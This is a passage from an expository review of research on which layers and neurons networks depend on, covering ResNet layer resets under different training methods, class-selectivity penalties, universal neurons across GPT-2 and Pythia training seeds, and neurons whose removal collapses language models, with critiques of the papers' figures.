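No layer was auxiliary under every training method. One 3 × 3 convolution in the last block of the third stage had an average criticality of 36% across the models, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, an augmentation method. Resetting this layer damaged the PixMix model nearly as much as a complete loss of information would have.

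Other layers were critical in all fifty models, including the network's first convolution, the final classification layer, and the convolution on the skip connection at the start of the first stage. In later stages, the skip convolution and the first ordinary convolution were usually critical too, but exceptions became more common with depth. Zhang and colleagues had found critical blocks in similar places. So the architecture seems to determine a core of critical layers, while the training method has more influence on the rest.

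Outside the first layer, 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine channels at a single position, tended to be more critical than 3 × 3 convolutions, which also combine neighbouring positions.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the program finds a small change to each training picture that makes the network more likely to get it wrong, and trains the network on the changed picture. The attack strength ε limits the size of the change. In some models, no colour value could change by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255. In others, ε limited the overall length of the change across all pixels.

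Average criticality rose with attack strength under both kinds of limit. Most of the increase was in the first two stages. Criticality rose slightly in the third stage and barely changed in the fourth, where, if anything, it fell.

This is the study's most convincing result because the fifteen models form a series of increasing attack strengths, starting at zero. A single unusual training run can't produce a steady trend across the series.

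Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that networks use more of their capacity when they have to withstand stronger attacks. They note that this fits earlier work in which larger networks benefited more from adversarial training.

Closer decisions may also have contributed to this result, but a real shift towards the early stages seems more likely. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 75.81% at zero attack strength to 54.53% at the strongest setting of the colour-value limit. In the toy network, a close decision made each unit critical on its own, and less accurate networks may similarly be easier to disturb. But closer decisions should make layers in every stage more critical, and the fourth stage didn't follow the trend. Its layers could have become more critical, since augmentation raised the criticality of several of them.

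The paper's abstract is misleading about adversarial training. It states that self-supervised learning and improved training recipes make early layers more important and leave deeper layers underused, while adversarial training shows "an opposite trend". In the detailed results, however, adversarial training also makes early layers more important. It differs in the later stages, where it didn't produce the many auxiliary layers that several self-supervised methods did.

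### Augmentation, self-supervised learning and modern recipes

Augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by cropping, recolouring or blending them. Most augmentation methods raised average criticality slightly, and the layers they affected varied. But Gavrikov and colleagues report that every method raised the criticality of the same four layers in the fourth stage.

They suggest this is because late layers respond to complex features such as shapes, and earlier work found that these augmentation methods make networks rely more on shape. However, the group also includes a model whose developers designed its training to favour texture. If its late layers became more critical too, greater reliance on shape can't be the whole explanation, unless that model also relied more on shape than the baseline did.

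PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images such as fractals, had a much stronger effect. The two PixMix models, one trained for 90 passes through the data and the other for 180, had the highest average criticality of the fifty models and no auxiliary layers. Both were also more accurate than the original ResNet-50, at 77.36% and 78.09%, so a network can be accurate even when all its layers matter.

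A self-supervised network first learns from unlabeled pictures, typically by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In these six models, only the final classification layer then learned from labels. Three of the methods, DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV, produced many auxiliary layers in the last three stages and made the early layers slightly more critical. Gavrikov and colleagues interpret this as a shorter decision process that relies on early operations.

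SimCLRv2, another self-supervised method, produced no auxiliary layers, and its pattern resembled that of PixMix. The SimCLRv2 and DINO models had almost the same accuracy, 74.90% and 75.28%, and both were trained without labels, so neither accuracy nor the absence of labels can explain the difference between them. The cause must be something more specific about the methods, unless the two runs happened to differ for other reasons.

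The modern recipes combine many adjustments to ordinary training with labels, often including longer training. They made early layers, especially the first two residual blocks, more critical and deeper layers less critical. The recipes usually include augmentation, which on its own made some of the deepest layers more critical. Other parts of the recipes must have outweighed this effect, but the comparison doesn't show which ones because each recipe changes many things at once.

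### How far the comparison can be trusted

Most training methods are represented by only one or two models, so some of the differences between methods could be due to random seeds. The models also come from many research groups, which chose their own optimisers and training lengths. These problems affect the adversarial series much less, and the two PixMix models at least have consistent results. Conclusions about any single augmentation method are far less secure.

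The training data were not quite identical either. Some augmentation methods add a few extra images, which Gavrikov and colleagues consider negligible. One model was trained only on stylised copies of the ImageNet pictures, which could reasonably count as a different data set because a painting-like style replaces the original textures.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested every model on the same ordinary photographs, so the test data didn't change along with the training. But they haven't yet established whether the patterns hold on corrupted or adversarially altered pictures. An adversarially trained network may rely on different layers when it is under attack.

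The results also varied between the three random resets of each layer. The standard error of 45% mentioned earlier is puzzling, because three values between 0% and 100% can have a standard error of at most 33 percentage points. The figure may be a standard deviation or a percentage of the average. Either way, small differences in a single layer's criticality deserve little weight.

Batch normalisation is a more serious complication. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored average from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a scale and shift learned in training. Gavrikov and colleagues left these layers unchanged when they randomised a convolution, so the stored values matched the trained weights, not the random ones.

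If a trained convolution's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 and its random replacement's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, batch normalisation still divides by 0.1, so the next layer receives values about ten times as spread out as usual. A training procedure that leaves small weights could therefore make a layer look critical partly because the replacement is badly scaled. Gavrikov and colleagues kept the batch normalisation layers to avoid disrupting the signal. Recomputing the stored averages and standard deviations after each reset would show how much of the measured criticality comes from this mismatch.

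Finally, the whole comparison concerns layers, so two training procedures could make the same layer critical while relying on different filters within it.

### Does higher criticality make a better network?

Across the fifty models, those with higher average criticality tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.46). Much of this correlation comes from the adversarially trained models, which have high criticality and low accuracy. Among the other 35 models, the correlation was only −0.17. If criticality and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about a third of the time in a sample of that size.

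PixMix improves several aspects of safety and robustness besides accuracy on ordinary pictures, and Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that higher criticality might go with "better" networks in this wider sense. They cite *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) as support, but that paper's main result was that networks with lower criticality tended to do better on new data.

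Chatterji and colleagues define criticality differently. They call a single convolution or fully connected layer a module. If θ<sup>0</sup> is the module's starting weights and θ<sup>F</sup> its trained weights, the weights on the straight line between them are

θ<sup>t</sup> = (1 − t) θ<sup>0</sup> + t θ<sup>F</sup>

At t = 1 the module has its trained weights, and at t = 0 it is back at the start. Chatterji and colleagues also add random noise with standard deviation σ to the module's weights. They then look for the values of t and σ, both between 0 and 1, that give the smallest value of

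t² ‖θ<sup>F</sup> − θ<sup>0</sup>‖² / σ²

while keeping the network's average training error below a chosen limit. This smallest value is the module's criticality. It is low if the module can return most of the way to its starting weights and still tolerate a lot of noise.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. If the first can go back to t = 0.1 with noise of σ = 0.1, its score is at most 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. If the best values for the second are t = 0.9 and σ = 0.05, its score is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400.

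A network's criticality is the sum of its modules' scores. Chatterji and colleagues ranked nine networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 by criticality and by the gap between training and test error. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. Criticality did best of the seven measures they compared, while the number of parameters scored only 0.16.

However, the measure ranked four versions of ResNet-18, which differed only in width, in exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-10. The widest network had the highest criticality but the smallest gap. So neither study gives good grounds for judging a network by its total criticality. The two scores also differ, because Gavrikov and colleagues measure only how much the output changes after a reset, while the score of Chatterji and colleagues also depends on how far the weights moved in training and how much noise they tolerate.

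### A different optimiser and different starting weights

Chatterji and colleagues also found a stable pattern of critical layers, unlike Gavrikov and colleagues, who found that the pattern varied. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation and reset one module at a time to its starting weights. In the standard version, resetting one convolution in the second stage greatly increased the training error, while resetting most other modules had little effect.

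Chatterji and colleagues changed the network's optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. They replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to all weights, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In another version, they changed the starting weights with a method called Fixup. The pattern of critical modules remained similar in both cases, so they concluded that it wasn't an artefact of one training method.

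The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they changed different parts of the training procedure. SGD and Adam both train the network towards the same goal, labelling ordinary pictures correctly. Adversarial training changes that goal by requiring the network to label altered pictures correctly too, and self-supervised learning replaces it for most of training. A change of goal plausibly has more effect than a change of optimiser on which layers a network needs.

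The task may also have hidden some effects. Chatterji and colleagues used the CIFAR data sets of small images, and ResNet-18 can classify CIFAR-10 with many of its layers reset. If most layers are already dispensable, a change in training can make few others dispensable. On ImageNet, where more layers are needed, the same change of optimiser might have a more visible effect.

The studies also reset modules differently. Chatterji and colleagues restored a module's own starting weights, to which the rest of the network may have adapted, while Gavrikov and colleagues used new random weights. Fixup further complicates the comparison because it starts the last convolution in each residual block at zero, so resetting that convolution switches off its output.

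It is also hard to tell how stable the pattern was, because Chatterji and colleagues show the similarity in figures but don't quantify it. A pattern with small shifts, like those Gavrikov and colleagues found for most augmentation methods, could still look similar.

Zhang and colleagues add a little evidence for stability. The contrast between critical and auxiliary layers was still pronounced when they trained with batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, even though the two together reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 34.8% to 25.0%.

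Together, these results suggest that the training objective matters more than the optimiser, but no single comparison above tests this directly. A direct test would require training one architecture on one data set with several objectives and optimisers, repeating each combination with several seeds, and using the same form of reset throughout.

### Transformers, and the limits of inspecting weights

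The ResNet results may not apply to transformers, and Gavrikov and colleagues list vision transformers among the architectures they want to examine next. But Kapl and colleagues found that depth-grown language models relied more on their late layers than conventionally trained ones, which shows that the training procedure can affect where the important layers lie in a transformer too.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tested whether researchers can judge a layer from its weights alone, without running the network on any data. It applied layer resets to a vision transformer and to the language models GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. If judging layers by their weights worked, comparing the effects of training procedures would take much less computation.

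The measure they tested is an exponent, α, that describes how the strengths of a layer's weight patterns are distributed. (It is unrelated to the relevance threshold.) If W is the layer's weight matrix, α is the exponent of the power law that best fits the eigenvalues of W<sup>T</sup>W. Earlier work had proposed that well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6. Other researchers have since used α to set each layer's learning rate and weight penalty, and to decide how much of each layer to prune.

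Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons and different starting weights, on handwritten digits. On average, the trained layers had exponents in the recommended range. But when the researchers reset some of the later hidden layers to their starting weights, many networks kept their accuracy while the exponent moved far outside the range. When they gave those layers new random weights instead, many networks lost most of their accuracy while the exponent stayed near 5. The exponent is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the network needs a layer's learned weights.

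Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of starting weights for a layer of this size, and even without any training, a small but noticeable share had an exponent in the recommended range of 2 to 6. They argue that the usual choice of starting weights partly explains why trained networks so often have exponents in this range.

They also found that when a reset preserved a network's accuracy, it preserved the network's behaviour more generally. This helps in comparing the layer studies, because measuring lost accuracy and measuring changes in the output probabilities could in principle give different results, but they seem to give the same result for the layers that these networks can do without.

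### Training neurons to be less selective

Nanda and colleagues found that the training objective strongly affects redundancy among the neurons in a network's last hidden layer. A more direct way to study single neurons is to add a term to the objective that acts on each one. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this for class selectivity, a neuron's tendency to respond much more to one class than to the others. They treated each convolutional filter as a neuron.

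If μ<sub>max</sub> is a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average activation for the other classes, its selectivity is

(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A filter with an average activation of 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

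During training, the program minimises

classification error − λ × average selectivity

where the average covers the convolutional layers. A negative λ penalises selectivity, and a positive λ rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting, so chance differences between runs are a much smaller problem here than in the fifty-model comparison.

In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a penalty on selectivity with λ = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At λ = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In a VGG16-like network on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall to a tenth of its usual level while accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point.

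Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward reduced accuracy, and at a λ of 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network might have reduced the penalty by spreading a class-selective signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Most of the network had therefore learned to represent the pictures less selectively.

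This shows that the training objective can greatly change how neurons respond while accuracy stays nearly the same. It doesn't show that different neurons became critical, because a neuron can matter without being selective. A less selective network might spread each decision over more neurons and so depend less on any one of them, or each neuron might contribute to more decisions, so that removing it does more damage. Ablating neurons in networks trained with and without the penalty from the same initial weights would distinguish these possibilities.

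There is one hint that the training procedure changes how many neurons can become critical. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in ResNet-20, networks trained with stronger rewards had more dead neurons, which never activate. Setting a dead neuron to zero changes nothing, so it can't be critical. However, further analyses ruled out dead neurons as the reason for the accompanying loss of accuracy.

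### When the penalty starts

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, used both the penalty and ablation. They first trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet in the ordinary way and set growing numbers of filters to zero. Removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing filters at random in the first three main stages, but more damage in the last stage.

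The selective filters in the first three stages therefore look relatively unimportant in a finished network. Ranadive and colleagues tested whether penalizing them during training would reduce accuracy, using a strong penalty (λ = −20) on those three stages. Accuracy was significantly lower on both the training pictures and new ones when the penalty applied from the start. The network was almost as accurate as usual when the penalty began after five passes through the training data.

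Only the first pass seemed to matter, since starting the penalty after one pass was about as harmless as starting it after five. Networks penalized only during the first few passes recovered, but it took them more than 20 further passes. Weak penalties made little difference regardless of when they started, which helps reconcile this result with the improvement Leavitt and Morcos found at λ = −1.

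The first pass seems to be a particularly sensitive time, although the strength of the penalty may have contributed to the damage. With λ = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the quantity that training minimises. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes adds ln 1000, or about 6.9, so the penalty could compete with the classification task at the start. After five passes, the classification error is smaller, which makes the same penalty relatively stronger, yet by then it did little harm.

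Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons give the network a crude early shortcut to the right class, and that later learning can build on it. They don't know how this improves the final network. Their experiment shows that neurons can look dispensable in a trained network even though suppressing their selectivity at the start of training would have made that network worse.

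## Do the same neurons become critical in every training run, and when?

Changing only the random seed, with the same architecture, data set and training procedure, is about the smallest change a researcher can make between two training runs, so it is the control for every larger change. Researchers can attribute a difference in which neurons are critical to the data or the training method only if it is larger than the difference between two runs that differ only in seed.

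Suppose a researcher matches the neurons of two networks trained on the same photographs with different seeds and finds that 32% of the critical ones correspond. If 30% correspond between a network trained on photographs and another trained on sketches, changing the data has added only 2 points to the difference. Without the same-data comparison, the effect of the data would look much larger.

Researchers often don't check whether their findings hold across training runs. *Position* (2026) notes that when they find a group of components responsible for some behaviour in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether the same group exists in a run with another seed. Checking requires repeating the training, which is expensive for a language model. *PolyPythias* (2025) makes this easier by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes.

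### Matching neurons by their activations

Since hidden neurons have no fixed order, researchers have to search the second run for the counterpart of each neuron in the first. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran the same text through both models and compared activations. If v<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron i, with average μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> over all tokens, its correlation with neuron j in the other model is

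ρ<sub>ij</sub> = E[(v<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>)(v<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)] / (σ<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>j</sub>)

where E is the average over tokens. Suppose neuron A has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four tokens. In the other run, neuron B has 0, 1, 2 and 5, and neuron C has 2, 0, 2 and 0. A's correlation is 0.98 with B and −0.41 with C, so B is the better match. B's activations are larger than A's, but correlation ignores scale.

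Four tokens would be far too few in practice, because some of the tens of thousands of candidates would match by luck. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Even then, the best of many candidates can correlate fairly well with a neuron just because the two models hold similar information. To estimate how well, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix. This replaces the neurons with random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, which carry roughly the same information but no longer correspond to single neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

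ϱ<sub>i</sub> = (1/|M|) Σ<sub>m</sub> ( max<sub>j</sub> ρ<sub>ij</sub> − max<sub>j</sub> ρ̄<sub>ij</sub> )

where M is the set of other models, the sum runs over each model m in it, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches in four other models correlate at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the best mixture in each correlates at 0.25, the excess is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold follows from theory.

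### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in random seed. In the reference model, 1,253 of the 98,304 feed-forward neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

A neuron could qualify as universal despite one poor match, because the excess is an average over four models. This seems to be uncommon, since the gap between a universal neuron's best and worst match was only 0.105 on average. Most of these neurons therefore have a recognisable counterpart in every run.

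Many of them have simple roles, which Gurnee and colleagues sorted into families.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | respond to one word or part of a word | first two layers |
| Position | respond to a token's place in the text | first three layers |
| Previous-token | respond to the token before, such as a comma | fifth to seventh layers |
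| Syntax | respond to plurals, negation or verb forms | throughout |
| Prediction | make a set of tokens, such as years, more likely | second half |
| Suppression | make such a set less likely | last few layers |

A few neurons adjust the model's confidence instead. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large output weights but hardly favours any token over another. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before making its prediction, so when this neuron adds a large vector, the rest of the stream shrinks and the prediction becomes less certain. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%, but the first token is still more likely. Removing such a neuron could therefore change the model's error without changing many of its answers.

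All five GPT-2 medium models had nearly the same distribution of prediction and suppression neurons across layers, and a neuron's closest counterpart in another model was usually at a similar depth. The number of these neurons in each layer therefore seems much more reproducible than most individual neurons are.

### Neurons without a counterpart

The other 95 to 99% of neurons may still carry information that the runs share. Suppose one run has two neurons with unrelated activations x and y of equal spread, and another has two neurons that compute (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Both pairs contain the same information, but no neuron in one run has a correlation above about 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

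*Convergent Learning* (2015) reports that groups of units in different image networks span the same sets of activation patterns but divide those patterns among individual units differently. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that this division differs even between wide image networks when they start from different weights. The neurons became more alike when the researchers gave the networks a few identical, frozen early layers, so some of the difference in later layers probably starts in earlier ones.

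The division isn't arbitrary either. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), units in image classifiers aligned better than chance across random seeds, between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared language models in a way that shows how large a change of seed is. They matched elements of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons, between Pythia-160M and twelve other models. The average correlation of the matches was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they rotated one model's activations at random. The gap is small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs.

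One of the twelve was another Pythia-160M with a different seed. Its matches were the best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered them by about as much as in the other pairs. So the agreement that depends on single units was about as weak between two seeds of one model as between models from different developers. Since a new seed alone produces this lack of agreement, a researcher who compared only models trained on different text could easily have blamed the text by mistake.

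Larger models have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from different families with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two feed-forward neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many matches, so its matching share is about a fifth of the smaller model's. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

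Dravid and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A network represents each of its most useful features with a separate neuron and mixes the others in ways that differ from run to run. If the usefulness of the r-th feature falls as r<sup>−β</sup>, their model predicts that the number of features with their own neuron grows as N<sup>1/β</sup>, where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2.

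This could explain why GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. But Pythia-160M is nearly as small as GPT-2 small, and its share is as low as GPT-2 medium's, so size can't be the only cause.

### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured universality across five GPT-2 small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The table shows the percentage of neurons above each of three thresholds of excess correlation.

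| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

They compared the reference model with one other model at a time, which is a looser test than averaging over four models, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture.

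At every threshold, the share after 100,000 steps was already more than 80% of the share after 300,000. Most of the growth must have come before the first measurement, in the first quarter of training, but the study doesn't show exactly when.

Nandan and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons stayed universal. Within a single run this needs no matching, because each neuron keeps the same index at every checkpoint. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, compared with about 5% if universality were reassigned at random between checkpoints. In the last two of the twelve layers, more than 90% stayed universal, while the fourth to sixth layers were less stable. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

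To test whether the universal neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured how much the model's prediction error rose and its output probabilities shifted. Removing all of them did substantial damage. When each layer was tested separately, the damage was by far the greatest in the first layer and much smaller in deeper ones, including the last layers, where the most persistent universal neurons are found.

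Removing all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 94% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, reportedly had a minimal effect. This is hard to accept. A fault in the ablation, or a control group smaller than described, would be a simpler explanation. The result should be independently replicated before anyone relies on the size of the contrast between universal and non-universal neurons.

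### Are universal neurons more critical than equally active ones?

Nobody has yet shown that being universal is what makes a neuron matter more. Nandan and colleagues compared universal neurons with all the rest, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in their layer and are active less often, but occasionally very strongly. Zeroing a neuron with large output weights removes a large vector from the residual stream, whether or not other runs contain a similar neuron.

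Duplicates could also increase the contrast. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-copies among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Removing every universal neuron removes all these copies, while removing a random group of the same size would usually leave some in place.

A fair comparison would set universal neurons against non-universal neurons from the same layers that are active equally often and equally strongly. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio models judge cognitive impairment, uses a similar control. For each of eight groups of neurons, it draws 20 comparison groups with the same number of neurons per layer, matched on average activation and on how often the neurons are active. A comparison for universal neurons should also match the size of the output weights.

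### When does importance settle?

In image classifiers, some neurons matter more at the start of training than at the end. Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks from different starting weights and measured class selectivity, a filter's preference for one class, after every pass through the data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell within a few passes in the first three main stages but stayed high in the last.

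They also removed the most selective filters at different points in training. In the network's first and third stages, this did more damage early in training than later, and the pattern was less clear in the second stage. Removing random filters was about equally harmful throughout training, so the change can't be explained by a barely trained network being more fragile in general.

Even early in training, removing random filters from these three stages did more harm than removing selective ones. The selective filters then became less important as training continued.

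Ranadive and colleagues think the early shortcut they propose arises because the network is nearly linear at first. Early and late layers held very similar information during the first few passes, which would allow late layers to reuse crude class signals from early ones. As the layers become more different, the network depends less on these signals. This fits the earlier result that a strong penalty on selectivity did lasting harm only if it started in the first pass. But rewarding selectivity in the early passes didn't improve the network.

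Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, also place the decisive changes early. They used the information in the weights to estimate how strongly layers were connected. Strong connections formed in the first few passes through the training data and didn't appear to change with further training. This result concerns whole layers, so individual neurons within them could still have exchanged roles.

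For language models, the timing depends on what a study measures. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) identifies the neurons that carry each of 16 concepts and compares the damage from removing them with the damage from removing each of 320 random groups of the same size. After 4.19 billion tokens of training, there were 2 concepts whose neurons caused more damage when removed than any random group did. The count rose to 8 after 84 billion tokens and was still 8 at the end of training. Chance alone would produce a count of about 0.05. The count therefore settled somewhere between 4.19 billion and 84 billion tokens, although the neurons themselves may have kept changing. The random groups had the same number of neurons but not necessarily the same activity, and ablation favours large neurons, a limitation noted in the paper.

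Agreement between runs can keep growing for longer. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 checkpoints and five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They again subtracted the correlation that remained after a random rotation. The difference averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after all 143,000 steps. It grew most after about 30,000 steps and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

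Nandan and colleagues found that most of their universal neurons had already formed after a quarter of training. This result and that of de Varda and colleagues can both be right, because the first study counted feed-forward neurons with very close counterparts, while the second averaged over all the units of the residual stream. A small group of neurons can settle early while the rest slowly become a little more alike across runs.

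### Different heads, similar organisation

A more direct way to test whether different runs rely on the same parts is to find the smallest set of components that can perform a task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) does this for attention heads, comparing GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. The task is to work out who receives something, as in "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. The models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate.

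The study tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model. It replaced each subset's activations with those from a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the five other models, each trained from a different seed, needed two. This agreement across seeds suggests that the extra head in GPT-2 small comes from its different training. The evidence is weaker when a set has to succeed more than 95% of the time, because the five models then needed two or three heads, so a new seed alone can change the number by one.

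The layer can also vary between runs. *Position* cites work in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing the meanings of an ambiguous word were in different layers in different runs.

The broader organisation may be more consistent. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained four small models with different starting weights and data orders. Each had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward neurons. For each head and each token, they calculated a score called susceptibility:

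χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The score comes from making many small random changes to the head's weights. φ is the resulting rise in the model's average error L, and ℓ is the model's error on this token. A negative score means that changes that raise the average error tend to raise the error on this token even more, so the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive score suggests that the head makes that prediction worse.

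Each token has 16 scores, one per head, and Wang and colleagues drew a map that places tokens with similar scores close together. In all four models, the same kinds of token, such as numbers, word endings and spaces, ended up in similar regions of the map, and the maps developed in a similar way. In the main model, tokens that continue a repeated phrase separated from the others between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of about 50,000, while the heads that handle repetition were forming. The individual heads that handle repetition differed between models.

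Wang and colleagues describe this as a universal "body plan", but the architecture leaves little room for another arrangement. Predicting a repeated phrase normally takes one head that looks at the previous token and another in a later layer that uses the result. In a two-layer model, the first head has to be in layer one and the second in layer two. The long, thin shape of the maps also reflects how most of the variation in the scores comes from all the heads supporting or opposing a token together. Comparing seeds of a deeper model, where the same pair of heads could form in many places, would be a much harder test.

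## Are the few neurons that can break a language model fixed by its architecture?

Most neurons in a language model have no close counterpart when the model is trained again from another seed, and removing any one of them usually changes very little. But some models contain small groups of neurons whose removal leaves the model unable to produce a sentence. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found such groups in 21 models and called them "intrinsic architectural dependencies". If that description is right, the groups should depend on a model's design rather than how it was trained.

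### How the search works

The search uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each token x<sub>t</sub> the probability P(x<sub>t</sub>), based on the tokens before it, its perplexity on T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln P(x<sub>t</sub>) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000. An even higher perplexity means the model is confident in the wrong tokens.

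Qin and colleagues gave each model the same 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the passage, repeated this 100 times, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. If a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of neuron s without noise and a<sub>s,i</sub> its activation in the i-th noisy run, the neuron's score is

(1/100) Σ<sub>i</sub> |a<sub>s</sub> − a<sub>s,i</sub>|

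They then set the highest-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped when the perplexity had risen at least tenfold. The neurons set to zero by that point are the model's critical neurons.

The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. In six of them, three neurons were enough. After losing its critical neurons, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responded to a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes. Gemma-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 10 to about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. (The paper's abstract seems to attribute this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but the perplexity of that model rose about 2,200-fold.)

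Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct collapsed less completely. Removing 45 neurons brought its perplexity to the tenfold limit, ending at about 100. When Qin and colleagues raised the limit to a hundredfold, removing 1,000 neurons wasn't enough to reach it.

Most of the critical neurons were in layers near the input or the output, in a component called the down projection. The feed-forward part of a layer in these models computes

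m = W<sub>down</sub> ( σ(W<sub>gate</sub> x) ⊙ W<sub>up</sub> x )

where x is the normalised residual stream, σ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gate and up projections expand the stream into a longer vector, whose elements are the feed-forward neurons of the previous sections. The down projection compresses that vector to the size of the stream again, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

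### What the study counts as a neuron

A critical "neuron" in the down projection is therefore probably one element of m, a single number that the layer adds to the stream, rather than a feed-forward neuron in the usual sense.

The study's total number of neurons is also puzzling. It reports that the five critical neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct make up 2.21 out of every hundred million, which implies a total of about 226 million. But a model of this design has only about 460,000 feed-forward neurons, or about 2 million units if the outputs of all the projections and activation functions are included. The implied total is more than a hundred times as large, probably because it counts each unit once for every token of some text. If so, the critical share is about 1 in 400,000 units, not 1 in 45 million. That is still extremely small, but the study's most striking figures, such as three neurons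 out of 1.1 billion, overstate how rare these neurons are.

### Why the collapse is sudden

Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small models. The table gives the perplexity after removing the most harmful combination of each size.

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
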